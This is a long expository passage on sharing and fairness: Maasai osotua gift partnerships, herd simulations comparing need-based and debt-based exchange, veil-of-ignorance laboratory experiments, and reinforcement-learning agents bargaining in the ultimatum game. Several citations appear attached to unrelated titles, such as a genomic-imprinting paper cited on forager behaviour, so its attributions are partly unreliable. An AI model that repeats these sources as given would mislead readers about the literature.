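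A partnership usually begins when one person asks another for a gift or a favour. From then on either may ask, but only when he is in need and only for as much as he needs. The other must give that amount if he can, and should not give more. The gift is often livestock, though it can be almost any good or service. Years may pass between gifts, and they may all go to the same partner if he is the one in need. Most of the men said nothing could end the relationship, and children inherit it when their parents die.

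One of them told Cronk about an ancestor called Kimbai, who was killed. The killers later asked a stranger for food and shelter, not knowing that he was Kimbai's osotua partner. The stranger's wife recognised Kimbai's belt on one of them, and the couple poisoned the killers. The family regards this revenge as an osotua gift, although Kimbai could never return it.

Loans, called *esile* (debt), follow different rules. Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperation in an Uncertain World*, explain that a borrower must give back an animal at least as valuable as the one he received, and that his heirs inherit the debt. A lender who gives up on repayment may call the borrower "Pasile" ("one whose debt I have forgiven") from then on, as a mild public reproach. Even using the verb "to pay" about an osotua gift is improper. The Samburu, who speak the same language, avoid making esile loans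 to brothers, in-laws and osotua partners, because they couldn't argue with such people over an unpaid debt.

In an osotua partnership, each side has the same obligation to help, but the gifts need not balance. An insurance policy has the same structure. The insurer owes nothing to a customer whose house is still standing, and a customer whose house has burned down doesn't have to pay the money back. Herders also often look for partners in a different ecological zone, as an insurer would want them to, because the wetter highlands have more disease and the lowlands have more drought.

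To see how the idea of osotua affects behaviour, Cronk had 100 Maasai men play 50 trust games. Each man received 100 Kenyan shillings, about a day's wage. The first player could give some of his money to the second, who was a stranger. Cronk tripled the gift, and the second player could give some back. In half the games, the players also heard "This is an osotua game."

| | No special wording | "This is an osotua game" |
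|---|---|---|
| Share given by first player | 38% | 31% |
| Return expected by first player | 90 shillings | 64 shillings |
| Share returned by second player | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The osotua wording was associated with smaller gifts, though the difference for first players alone could easily be chance. This makes sense if osotua calls to mind need and restraint instead of general generosity, since neither player had said he needed anything. An experimenter who measures fairness by gift size could then mistake a strict norm of mutual help for a weak one.

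### Comparing gifts with loans

Aktipis and colleagues compared the two customs in a computer simulation. Each of two households starts with 70 animals and needs at least 64 to support itself. Herds grow by an average of 3.4% a year, up to a maximum of 600. Each year a household has a 10% chance of a disaster, which kills about 30% of its herd. A household that stays below 64 for two years in a row drops out.

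Under these conditions, ten years of average growth and one average disaster reduce a herd of 70 animals to about 68. Mean herd size rises slightly because a few lucky herds become very large, but a typical herd shrinks, and it can lose only six animals before it is too small.

Under the *need-based* rule, a household asks for help only when it has fewer than 64 animals, and its partner gives the amount requested if that leaves the partner at least 64. For example, a household that falls from 80 animals to 56 asks for eight, and a partner with 80 can give them and still have 72. Under the *account-keeping* rule, the receiver must repay the loan when it can, loses its good standing if it takes too long, and gets no second loan until it has repaid the first. In a third version of the simulation, the households never help each other.

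Pairs using the need-based rule survived longest, followed by the account-keepers. Households without exchange did worst.

| Rule | Correlation between partners' survival times | Inequality of herds (Gini coefficient) |
|---|---|---|
| No exchange | −0.01 | 0.576 |
| Account-keeping | 0.40 | 0.516 |
| Need-based transfers | 0.54 | 0.418 |

The correlations, calculated from 10,000 runs per rule, measure how far the partners came to share the same fate. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every household has the same wealth and 1 when one household has everything.

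The difference between the rules matters most when disasters come close together. A household that has just borrowed enough to get back to 64 falls to about 45 if disaster strikes again. The need-based rule lets it ask again, but an account-keeping partner refuses because of the unpaid loan. That partner may then lose the only household that could have helped it later. But these account-keepers are stricter than many real lenders. Villagers in the Philippines often forgave part of a debt when the borrower was in trouble, and a simulation with that kind of loan would probably show a smaller gap between the rules.

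Sharing also helped less when disasters were very rare, because every herd survived, or very frequent, because none did. Neither kind of sharing reliably did better than not sharing unless households gave at least 80% of the time when the rules required it. In later simulations with networks of 30 to 100 households, the advantage of need-based giving shrank as disasters became more likely to strike every household at once. The Maasai experienced something like this in the late nineteenth century, when drought and epidemics killed people and cattle over a wide area. They call the period *Emutai*, roughly "the wiping out", and it ended in civil war between sections of the Maasai.

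Aktipis and colleagues conclude that keeping track of debts suits predictable needs. If one person always runs short on Tuesdays and another on Fridays, they can trade. Ranchers in the American Southwest also distinguish predictable needs from unpredictable ones. They expect neighbours to return a day's work at branding time but not to repay help after an injury.

### Why a selfish partner might give

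The agents in this simulation follow their rules automatically, so it doesn't explain why a household would give when it could refuse. Aktipis (2015), in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, suggests an answer by adapting Hamilton's rule. Giving is worthwhile if

s > 1/d,

where s is the giver's stake in the receiver's survival and d is how much more the receiver needs the gift than the giver does. For kin, s comes from shared genes. It can also come from the chance that the receiver will one day save the giver.

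In the forager example, the lucky forager loses 0.13 by handing over the first unit of food, and the hungry one gains 1.00. The gift is worth making if her stake in him is above about 13%, even if he never returns that particular unit. Handing over half her food would require a stake of about 41%. A small gift can therefore be justified when the recipient is in great need, even if he matters only a little to the giver, but an equal split requires a closer tie.

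The rule may favour small partnerships. A herder with one partner loses all his insurance if that partner fails, but a herder with 15 can let one fail and rely on the rest, so he presumably has a smaller stake in each.

### Greedy requests and stingy refusals

A partner can abuse osotua by refusing to give when he can, or by asking when he isn't in need. Lightner and colleagues added both kinds of cheating to the herd simulation, with groups of 2 to 16 households. Refusals did great harm, especially in larger groups, because they had more to gain from sharing. If everyone always refused, only about a quarter of households lasted 50 years. Needless requests did almost no harm, as long as households also asked when they were in need.

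Every household in a simulated group had the same tendency to cheat, so needless requests went in all directions and partly cancelled out. The simulation therefore doesn't show what would happen if one greedy household joined a group of honest ones and took from them year after year. Real herders would have some protection against this because livestock is hard to hide. Among 183 Mukogodo Maasai herders, the number of animals in a man's herd almost exactly matched the number he owned, so men were not hiding much of their wealth in friends' herds.

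Lightner and colleagues also asked 218 Maasai in northern Tanzania to imagine that they had 20 cows and that an osotua partner asked for some. In one version, drought had left the partner short of food, and in the other he wanted cattle to pay for marrying a second wife. People offered an average of 2.8 cows after the drought and 2.4 for the marriage, and only one person refused to give anything. Need made a small difference, in the direction the insurance account predicts. People may be more generous with imaginary cows than with real ones, however. Many participants also said that they had osotua with "everyone", which is much looser than the partnerships that Cronk's interviewees described.

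### The shape of a sharing network

When people have many possible sharing partners, who is connected to whom matters. In the model by Plana and colleagues, only some members of a community hunt. A successful hunter eats one portion and passes the rest to a randomly chosen contact, who does the same, until the food runs out. Anyone who goes too long without eating dies. If two hunters each succeed 20% of the time, someone who always gets food from both hunters' kills eats 36% of the time, which is 20% plus 20% minus the 4% of the time when both succeed.

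A computer search then looked for networks that gave people equal access to food while keeping long runs of hunger rare. When food was scarce and unpredictable, the best networks could consist of close-knit groups around the hunters, with few links between groups. These groups resembled the household clusters anthropologists have observed in real camps. But agents in the model always pass on their surplus, and the search scores the network as a whole, so the results can show which arrangements would insure people well but not whether a hunter would want to stay in one.

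### A small and unusual sample

Most of this evidence comes from a few well-studied peoples, and comparisons across more societies give less clear results. Ahedo, Caro and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the relationship between food sharing practices and socio-ecological variables*, compared 22 small societies, 18 in the Americas and four in Siberia. Differences in environment, livelihood and location could not by themselves explain how food sharing varied. This suggests that local tradition shapes sharing in ways that a calculation of risk would not predict. It doesn't refute the insurance account, because the study compared customs for distributing food, not how much risk people pooled.

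Using living foragers as a guide to the distant past adds another uncertainty. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that living hunter-gatherers offer valuable insights into how humans adapted in the past. *Evolution of Genomic Imprinting with Biparental Care* advises caution because living foragers' behaviour may have diverged considerably from that of ancestral societies. The Ache foraging parties in the data, for example, set out from a mission where people grew crops, and they were smaller than the bands in which the Ache had lived before contact with outsiders. Binmore's history of fairness relies on the egalitarianism of modern foragers, so it depends on their resembling ancestral foragers fairly closely.

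### Who counts as needy

Insurance gives people a reason to help those who may help them later, which can leave out the very poor and outsiders. In *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, Ross and Pisor (2025) studied two Colombian communities, one coastal and one inland, where Afrocolombian and Indigenous Emberá people live side by side. Residents of both communities described the same norm, that people should take from those who can afford it and leave money for those who need it more.

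When reporting actual gifts, however, people named wealthier neighbours more often as recipients of food and money. Ross and Pisor point out that better-off people help one another too, especially on the coast, where fishing catches are unpredictable, and that a wealthy friend is better able to help in a crisis. Giving to wealthier neighbours makes sense as insurance, but an impartial observer who took diminishing returns into account would give the same gifts to the poor.

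In one experiment, 230 people looked at photographs of the adults in their community, each with a 500-peso coin on it, and chose which coins to take for themselves. Most Afrocolombians on the coast left coins for Emberá people more often than for other Afrocolombians. Inland, most players took coins more often from the other ethnic group than from their own. In both places, Afrocolombian households were on average about 3.7 times as wealthy as Emberá households. But many inland Afrocolombians thought their Emberá neighbours were as comfortable as the Emberá on a nearby reserve, and often refused these neighbours' requests for food. Some inland Emberá said they took coins from people who had not helped them when they were hungry and asked.

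Ross and Pisor therefore attribute the difference mainly to beliefs about who is in need. However, they did not measure each person's beliefs. Rivalry could also be part of the explanation, because the two groups are more evenly matched in size and power in the inland district.

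## Laboratory experiments on choices behind a veil

A herder who helps a neighbour may be insuring himself, or he may care about the neighbour, and field studies can rarely separate the two motives. In a laboratory, the same person can choose twice, once when only her own money is at stake and once when a stranger's pay also depends on her choice. If choices behind a veil reflect only caution about one's own payoff, she should choose the same way both times.

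### The same gamble with and without a stranger

Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, made this comparison with 167 students in Mannheim, who each earned about 16 euros in an hour. Each student decided how to divide 12 euros between a strong position, which starts with all the money, and a weak one, which starts with none. The weak position gains only 50 cents for every euro the strong one gives up. Moving 4 euros therefore leaves the strong position with 8 and the weak one with 2, while moving 8 leaves each with 4.

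The task had three versions. In the dictator version, the student knew that she had the strong position and that a stranger had the weak one. In the risk version, she had an even chance of each position, and nobody got the money in the other. In the veil version, she had the same even chance, but a stranger got the money in the other position. Every student played the risk version and one of the other two, and Hörisch paid out on every choice.

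Some money is lost in each transfer so that the experiment can detect concern for the stranger. Without this loss, any cautious student would split the money equally in the risk version, and concern for the stranger could not make her split it more equally behind the veil. With the loss, full insurance lowers her expected pay from 6 euros to 4. A selfish student whose utility was the square root of her winnings would move 4 euros.

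| | Dictator | Risk | Veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average moved, all students | €1.61 | €3.07 | €3.48 |
| Average moved, men | €0.76 | €2.72 | €2.81 |
| Average moved, women | €2.37 | €3.69 | €5.00 |

Students behind the veil moved more than twice as much as students who knew they were in the strong position. Caution could account for most of this difference, since students moved nearly as much in the risk version, where there was no stranger to care about. The foragers' morning and evening judgements differ in the same direction as the students' choices.

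The men's averages in the risk and veil versions were almost identical. Women moved 1.31 euros more when a stranger was involved, and Hörisch concludes that they also valued equality for its own sake. This difference between the sexes is uncertain, because only 40 women played the veil version and a test of whether the stranger affected women more than men fell just short of statistical significance. The abstract of the published version, *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2010), attributes the concern for equality to many subjects and does not mention their sex.

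Individual choices also varied in ways the averages don't show. Of the 131 students who played both the risk and the veil versions, 44% moved the same amount in each, 35% moved more behind the veil and 21% moved less. Among men, 24% moved more and 23% moved less, so the changes cancelled out. Some of this variation may be inconsistency, which the experiment couldn't measure because nobody played the same version twice. The instructions also differed, describing the roll of a die in the risk version and two participants in the veil version.

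Only 18 of the 131 students chose equal payoffs behind the veil, as maximin requires, and 14 of those 18 had not fully insured themselves when only their own payoff was at stake. Harsanyi objected that parties who follow maximin must be treating the worst position as almost certain to be theirs. But these 14 took some risk with their own money, so a more natural explanation is that they wanted the stranger to have as much as they did.

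Support for maximin in other experiments has ranged from almost none to a large majority. Hörisch cites two paid studies in which about a fifth of subjects chose in line with it, and an unpaid one in which between 65% and 83% did. She also describes a 1979 experiment by Curtis in which subjects divided $3 between the high and the low scorer in a test of motor skill. Only 13% chose as maximin requires when they knew which scorer they were, compared with 52% when they did not. The cost of equality probably explains part of this variation, since equal payoffs in Mannheim meant destroying a third of the money.

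The small stakes are also a problem, because the case for sharing among foragers rests on diminishing returns, and 12 euros is too little to change how much a student values another euro. If her utility is the square root of all her money, she should move nothing in the risk version as long as she has at least 4 euros outside the experiment. Yet 68% of the students moved something. They must have treated the 12 euros as separate from the rest of their money, or disliked risk for some other reason. So the experiment measures people's caution about small gambles, which may be quite different from a hungry person's caution about food.

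The veil in these experiments also hides little. A student behind it knows her sex, her talents and her bank balance. She really has an even chance of each position, which makes her more like a forager in the morning than like the heir to the good valley.

### Predicting the veil choice from its parts

Kariv and Zame (2009), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, prove that under certain assumptions, a person's choices behind a veil can be deduced from how she gambles with her own money and how she divides money with a stranger when there is no risk.

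Behind the veil, the option that leaves 8 euros and 2 is a coin toss between 8 euros for the participant with 2 for the stranger, and the reverse. The first step is to find her *selfish equivalent* for each outcome, meaning the sum she would like just as much if the stranger got nothing. If she values a stranger's euro at a quarter of her own, the two outcomes are worth 8.50 and 4 euros to her. The second step is to replace the outcomes with those sums. This requires an independence assumption, roughly that how much she likes an outcome does not depend on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. The option is then an ordinary gamble over her own money, and its value to her depends on her attitude to risk.

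The method has a surprising consequence for the Mannheim task. Suppose this woman's attitude to risk follows the square-root curve. Alone, she would move 4 euros. Behind the veil, she moves nothing, because that is equivalent to a toss between 12 and 3, with an expected utility of 2.60, whereas moving 4 euros is equivalent to a toss between 8.50 and 4, with an expected utility of 2.46. Caring about the stranger makes her choose *less* equally, because the stranger is lucky when she is unlucky, and the money lost in the move hurts them both. The students who moved less behind the veil may have been reasoning this way, so their choices don't show that they were less concerned about others.

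Two special cases are easy to test. A person who gives strangers nothing when there is no risk should make the same choices behind the veil as when she gambles alone. A person who treats a stranger's money exactly like her own should make the same choices behind the veil as when she divides money without risk.

Kariv and Zame tested both predictions on subjects from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Yale Law School. Each subject made dozens of choices by clicking on a line on a computer screen. Each point on the line was a different division between two accounts, and the exchange rate between the accounts kept changing. For most subjects, a stable set of preferences could explain nearly all their choices in a given setting. Their preferences varied widely, from maximising the total to always equalising.

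Many of the selfish subjects chose alike in the risk and veil settings, but a substantial number did not. Some of those who treated both people's money alike also failed their test. The 2009 presentation doesn't give the number of subjects or their pay, and Kariv and Zame say that one of their main statistical tests was too weak to tell selfish subjects from the others. The result still poses a problem for the view that veil choices reflect only caution and generosity.

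Kariv and Zame suggest that these people's preferences may break the independence assumption. Peter Diamond's example of Ann and Ben shows how that could happen. Someone who would rather toss a fair coin for the prize than give it to Ann cares about what might have happened as well as what did. Behind a veil, both people have the same chance of the larger share, so someone with this preference might accept an unequal division there but reject the same division if the positions were fixed.

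### Looking at the worst outcome

"2% of society lives in poverty" is a statement about inequality, and "you have a 2% chance of living in poverty" is a statement about risk. *Biases in choices about fairness* points out that the two are equivalent for someone behind a veil. In 2016, Tatsuya Kameda and his colleagues asked whether people treat them as equivalent even when nobody mentions a veil. Their paper, *Rawlsian maximin rule operates as a common cognitive anchor in distributive justice*, compares how people divide money among others with how they gamble for themselves.

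The subjects divided money among three other people and, separately, chose lotteries for themselves. According to *Economics of the community mechanism*, those who favoured the poorest recipient also tended to choose lotteries with the highest minimum payoff, and those who favoured the largest total preferred riskier lotteries that paid more on average. Even subjects who didn't choose the option with the highest minimum tended to look at the lowest payoff. Brain scans linked this attention to the lowest payoff to the right temporoparietal junction, a region that other research associates with taking another point of view.

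This laboratory result comes closest to Binmore's idea that imagining oneself hungry tomorrow and imagining oneself as somebody else draw on the same ability, but it is far from establishing it. Kappes, Kahane and Crockett (2016), in *From risk to fairness*, caution that activity in the same region does not mean that the same neurons are at work. A shared mechanism in adults also does not show which use of it came first. People may also just have a habit of checking the smallest number in any list.

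Ogawa, Ueshima and colleagues (2018), in *Deciding for others as a neutral party recruits risk-neutral perspective-taking*, followed this up with 60 people in a behavioural experiment and 24 in a scanner. Each person made 36 choices between lotteries for themselves and 36 for an anonymous stranger. Every lottery had three equally likely prizes. The analysis assumes that a person values a lottery at

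α × (smallest prize) + (1 − α) × (average prize),

and estimates α from the choices. An α of 0 means that only the average matters, and an α of 1 is maximin.

With two equally likely outcomes, this is Buchak's rule in another notation, where α equals 1 − 2r(½). In the earlier example, someone with an α above about 0.43 would choose policy X (4 and 4) over policy Y (9 and 2).

The average α was well above zero for both the subjects' own lotteries and the stranger's, and the two averages did not differ significantly. Kappes and colleagues had reported that Kameda's subjects were more likely to follow maximin when dividing money among others than when gambling for themselves. Both findings can be right, because Ogawa's subjects chose for only one stranger and so had no inequality between recipients to consider.

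The process did differ between choices for oneself and choices for a stranger. In the behavioural experiment, the prizes were hidden until the subject pointed at them. People tended to point at the smallest prizes first in both tasks, but this tendency was weaker when they were choosing for the stranger. In the scanner, activity in the temporoparietal junction followed the smallest prize in people's own lotteries and the average prize in the stranger's. If this activity does reflect imagining the outcome from the recipient's side, people seem to imagine the worst for themselves and something more typical for a stranger, which fits poorly with a single process that handles both.

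In *Distributive justice and risky decisions*, Kodani, Saito and colleagues (2021) added a veil task, in which people chose a distribution without knowing their own place in it. They again found that people who chose maximin distributions for others tended to choose maximin gambles for themselves. The strength of this link depended on what people chose behind the veil.

People who dislike inequality may be concerned for the poorest or may dislike the spread itself, and most experiments don't separate these motives. In *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?*, people who divided money among others rejected the option with the largest total 73% of the time. Their choices were more closely related to the size of the smallest share than to the spread. *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* found a similar but weaker preference when 68 people had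 to allocate harm. On 59% of trials, they spread the harm over a group so that one person wouldn't bear a large share, although this increased the total harm.

Kappes and colleagues point out that in Kameda's experiments, helping the worst-off cost the group fairly little. They doubt that people would still choose maximin if it barely helped the poorest person and cost everyone else a great deal. The Mannheim students faced a much higher cost, and most refused to bear it in full.

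### Groups that choose a principle

Rawls's parties must agree on a principle for a whole society. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested his predictions that people behind a veil would agree unanimously and would choose the difference principle. According to Hörisch's summary of these paid group decisions, no group chose to maximise the lowest income. The most popular choice was to maximise the average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

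Frohlich and Oppenheimer later ran the experiment with university students in Florida, Manitoba, Maryland and Poland. In most sessions, the group first chose a principle, and then each member drew an income class at random. In others, members knew that they would earn money from a task, but not what the task was. Overall, 78% of the groups chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum income.

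How much this differs from maximin depends on the floor. Alongside policies X and Y, we can add a policy Z that gives the two people 7.5 and 3.

| Principle | Choice |
|---|---|
| Maximise the lowest | X (4 and 4) |
| Maximise the average, floor of 4 | X (4 and 4) |
| Maximise the average, floor of 3 | Z (7.5 and 3) |
| Maximise the average, no floor | Y (9 and 2) |

Agreeing on a floor therefore settles rather little until the group names a figure. In North America, the average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year, slightly above the $10,000 that the experimenters had set as a hypothetical poverty line. In Poland it was $19,700. Groups in both places liked the same principle but would have used it to choose quite different societies.

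The North American floors look like insurance against disaster. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued against Rawls in 1973 that people insure their houses because losing one with no money to replace it would be a calamity, and that this gives them no reason to keep raising the minimum once it is acceptable. Some students reasoned this way. One said she was fairly confident of earning well outside the experiment but had no idea whether she would be good at the experimenters' task, so she wanted a system in which nobody left with nothing.

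Other subjects took their real prospects into account. One student expected to be making a great deal of money by fifty and didn't want to settle for an average amount. Frohlich and Oppenheimer checked for this kind of bias and found that differences in background and attitudes did not predict which principle a group chose. That is reassuring, but the subjects were all students. Most students do not yet know what they will earn, so they are closer to a real veil of uncertainty than a fifty-year-old landlord is, and this may partly explain their agreement.

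Members had mostly rated a floor above the other principles before they began to talk. This suggests that groups didn't choose it just to finish the discussion, although it is an obvious compromise between people who want the highest average and people who want the highest minimum. In a later group experiment with 470 participants at two sites, only 11% ranked maximising the lowest income first.

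A follower of Rawls could object that none of these experiments tests his theory. Teng, Wang and Yang's *Justice, What Money Can Buy* distinguishes between applying the difference principle to final incomes, where earlier studies found little support for it, and applying it to Rawls's primary goods, such as the social bases of self-respect. People who would gamble with income above a decent minimum might still refuse to gamble with their standing as equals. This objection defends Rawls's theory but makes his prediction much harder to test with cash.

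### Judging a case after imagining the veil

These experiments all measure what people choose behind a veil. The psychologists Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested whether imagining a veil changes how people later judge the case without it. Their 2019 experiments, described by Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, had two stages.

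One experiment used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one person off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five people on the track. Few people approve of pushing. In the first stage, some subjects imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people and said what they would selfishly want. Pushing gave them a five-in-six chance of survival instead of one in six. In the second stage, everyone judged the ordinary version, and those who had done the exercise were more likely to approve of pushing. The same happened with dilemmas about charity, healthcare and self-driving cars.

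The exercise makes people calculate and imagine other points of view, and that alone might have changed their answers. To check, Huang, Greene and Bazerman asked 735 people about a car that can either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. One group imagined having a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger, which is the impartial figure, and the other imagined a nine-in-ten chance. Both groups had to calculate, but the group with impartial odds was more willing afterwards to have the car save the pedestrians.

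This shows that the odds matter, though people's wish to be consistent may have contributed to the result. Anyone with a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger has a selfish reason to want the car to stay on course, and after saying so, she may feel some pressure to say it again. The comparison could therefore exaggerate how much impartial thinking adds. This problem cannot explain the results of the other experiments, where the comparison group had done no exercise, but people's wish to stay consistent with their first answer could have contributed to those results too.

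The 2021 experiments took place online during the pandemic, when American hospitals feared running out of ventilators. In the scenario, a 65-year-old arrives at a hospital just before a 25-year-old, and only one ventilator is left. Whoever gets it will live to 80, and the other will die. Subjects judged whether it was acceptable for the doctor to give the ventilator to the younger patient. Some first imagined that they had an even chance of being either patient.

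The first study had 414 participants and the second, a replication, had 1,276. In both, imagining the veil made people more willing to save the younger patient. The effect was largest among older participants, who opposed favouring younger patients unless they had done the exercise. Those who had done it supported favouring them, which removed the difference between older and younger participants. This is good evidence that self-interest had shaped their ordinary judgement, since the exercise gave them no new facts about the case.

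Experiments with the ventilator case show that people become more impartial, but not whether they follow Harsanyi's averaging or Rawls's maximin, because both rules favor saving the younger patient. Saving that patient gives an average of 27.5 more years of life behind the veil, against 7.5 for saving the older one. It also gives the better minimum if one counts whole lives, because the shorter life ends at 65 instead of 25.

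The choices were also hypothetical. Older participants gave up a principle that would have favoured people like them, but their own access to a ventilator was not at stake. Participants made the moral judgement directly after the exercise, so the experiments don't show whether an older member of a hospital committee would still hold the same view a month later, when she might need a bed herself.

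### Helping when nobody can enforce it

In the experiments with paid choices behind a veil, the experimenter carries out whatever the subject chose. A student who chose behind the veil to move 4 euros away from the strong position could not take them back after drawing that position. The experiments therefore leave out the foragers' main problem, which is keeping the agreement.

In *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game*, Cronk, Aktipis and colleagues (2019) had 198 undergraduates at Rutgers University play a computer game in anonymous pairs. Each player managed a stock of resources that grew, shrank and suffered random shocks. Players could see each other's stocks, ask each other for help and refuse such requests. A player whose stock stayed below a threshold for three periods in a row dropped out and could earn no more in that round. Players received $5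 for showing up and another dollar for every 15 units they harvested. They played four rounds of 20 periods, with a new partner each time.

Forty of the students simply played. The others first read a text about a real sharing system, either *osotua* among the Maasai or hay sharing among ranchers in Nevada, and later took a quiz on it. For half of the readers, the game also had a name, "The Osotua Game" or "The Rancher Game".

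The idea was that readers would coordinate better. In an earlier computer simulation of herders, the share of households that survived 50 years depended on which custom each partner followed.

| | Partner gives according to need | Partner keeps accounts |
|---|---|---|
| **Household gives according to need** | 30% | 23% |
| **Household keeps accounts** | 29.5% | 25% |

Both partners do best if both give according to need, but a household that gives freely to a partner who keeps accounts does worst of all. From these figures, giving according to need is the better choice only for a household that is more than 80% sure its partner will do the same. Two sensible people could easily keep tracking debts because they lack that confidence, and a story they have both read might give it to them.

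Readers gave 0.65 standard deviations more on average and agreed to more requests. They were also more willing to give again before being repaid and to ask again before repaying. Neither the text they had read nor whether the game had a name made a significant difference, so the four groups of readers could be pooled. The number and size of requests hardly changed, presumably because players asked when a shock left them short.

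In Cronk's earlier trust game, players given the osotua wording had made smaller gifts. The contrast with the new game supports his reading of the custom as a rule about need, because nobody in the trust game had said he needed anything, while in the new game each player could see the other's stock run down.

The result is weaker as evidence about self-interest. Students who read a text praising generous herders may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see, and the comparison group read nothing. Readers also did not survive longer, because the game was so easy that more than half the players in both groups lasted all 80 periods. The insurance account also predicts that people will give more when luck varies more, but greater volatility had no significant effect on giving. Cronk and colleagues think this may also be because survival was so easy.

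They suggest that most people can work out the logic of the game without a text, since players who had read nothing also helped each other. Visitors to a San Francisco science museum played a similar game with virtual cattle, and most seemed to grasp it quickly. The helping could come from foresight or from a habit that people brought with them. A better test would look at the last few periods of each round, when a player will soon have a new partner and has almost nothing to gain from keeping the current one alive. Cronk and colleagues added up or averaged behaviour over the whole game, so their results do not show whether the help continued to the end.

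## Fairness among agents that learn from payoffs

An experimenter has to infer a student's motives from her choices when she gives money away behind a veil, but a programmer decides what counts as a payoff for a software agent. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually learns to choose the actions that led to higher totals. If agents that get no reward for being fair still divide things evenly, generosity can't be the reason. Whether they resemble people bargaining before they know their luck depends largely on how the programmer calculates their total reward.

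### How the programmer keeps score

Suppose one program, or *policy*, plays both foragers and has to learn only how many of the 16 units to hand over when it is lucky. A programmer might adjust the policy to raise the sum of the two foragers' utilities. That sum is 4 if the lucky forager keeps everything and 5.66 if they split the catch equally, so the policy learns to split it equally. Because the sum is twice the average, raising it also raises average utility, which is what Harsanyi's impartial observer would maximise.

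Now suppose the programmer keeps the single policy and the random luck, but adjusts each choice using only the payoff of the forager who made it. The lucky forager does better by keeping everything. The hungry forager makes no choice, so her low payoffs don't change the policy, and it never learns to share. Assigning roles at random doesn't help, because it affects only how often the policy is trained in each role.

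A selfish score can still lead to sharing if the programmer applies it to the whole policy. She could alter the policy slightly, let the altered version play against itself in both roles, and keep the change if a player's average payoff rises. That average is half the sum of the two payoffs, so halving again scores highest. This procedure resembles an earlier self choosing a policy before learning its luck, but it leads to sharing only because both foragers change together. If a version that halves played against one that keeps everything, it would score lower and the programmer would discard it.

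These examples use utilities with diminishing returns. Most experiments reward agents in money or points, so an agent with an even chance of receiving either share has no insurance motive to split equally. In an ultimatum game over 1 unit of money, the two payoffs add up to 1 whenever the responder accepts. Training on the sum teaches a policy to avoid refusals, but not to prefer an accepted offer of half to an accepted offer of a tenth.

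Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) give other reasons for not training agents on a joint reward in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Using a joint reward assumes away the question of how individuals come to act altruistically. It also rewards each agent for things the others did, which makes learning harder as the group grows. Agents trained this way also adapt too closely to their particular partners.

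### Learners and their earlier selves

The way an agent learns also affects whether it would pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging. Many reinforcement learners estimate the value of a situation from present and future rewards. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that such learners must end up "updateful", the opposite of updateless. A more updateless learner would need a measure of value that also includes past rewards.

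In the mugging, a learner that has seen the coin land tails always loses money by paying, so it learns to refuse. If Omega predicts this, the learner gets nothing after heads. A programmer who tested whole policies over many tosses and kept the best would select one that pays after tails.

The same paper reports a proof by Bell and colleagues that learners that store a value for each action can fail when the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's choice. In various problems of this kind, they either never settle on a policy or fail to learn the best one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) discusses Newcomb's problem, the best-known example, in connection with learners that guard against the worst case. These learners resemble a maximin chooser more than someone who averages over a prior.

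So an ordinary learner has no reason to share out of regard for its earlier self. If such learners divide money evenly, the explanation should be what they can gain from each other later.

### Holding out for half

In *Decoding fairness* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues had two learners play the ultimatum game for more than 100 million rounds. The proposer offered 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the money, and at the same time the responder chose one of these shares as the least it would accept. The learners took turns in the two roles, and each was rewarded only with the money it received.

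They used a method called *Q-learning*, in which a player keeps a table with a value for each action in each situation. The situation here is what the proposer and responder chose in the previous round, so there are nine. Each player has two tables, one for proposing and one for responding. It takes the action with the highest value, except that 1% of the time it picks at random. It then replaces the value Q of the action it took with

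(1 − α) × Q + α × (payoff + γ × best value in the next situation).

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor γ plays the same part as the foragers' δ.

Players that forgot slowly (small α) and gave a lot of weight to future payoffs (large γ) mostly offered and demanded half, for example when α was 0.1 and γ was 0.9. Players that gave little weight to future payoffs usually settled on 0.3. So did many that forgot quickly, though their behaviour was less stable. Fairness also depended on the size of the low offer. When it was 0.1, players nearly always chose half. At 0.25 they did so about 80% of the time, and at 0.45 they chose the low and equal options about equally often.

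In the first of two learning phases, which lasted roughly 60,000 rounds, players abandoned choices that led to failed deals or poor payoffs. Responders stopped demanding 0.8, which rarely got them anything, and proposers stopped offering it. That left three combinations: both choosing half, both choosing 0.3, and a proposer offering half to a responder that would have accepted 0.3.

The last combination then broke down because proposers learned that they could offer less. Responders getting 0.3 sometimes tried demanding half. If the proposer raised its offer, both settled on half; otherwise the deals failed and the responder went back to accepting 0.3. Once a pair had formed either habit, occasional random choices rarely changed it.

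A calculation suggests why agents usually settle on an equal split. Suppose the roles are fixed and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A responder that accepts 0.3 in every round gets a discounted total of 3. One that refuses for k rounds and then gets half forever receives 5 × 0.9ᵏ, which is more than 3 for up to four rounds of refusal. A proposer that holds out for 0.7 instead of settling for half comes out ahead only if the responder gives in after at most three failed rounds.

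| The two offers in dispute | Failed rounds the responder can afford | Failed rounds the proposer can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.5 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.3 or 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.4 or 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 | 4 | 8 |

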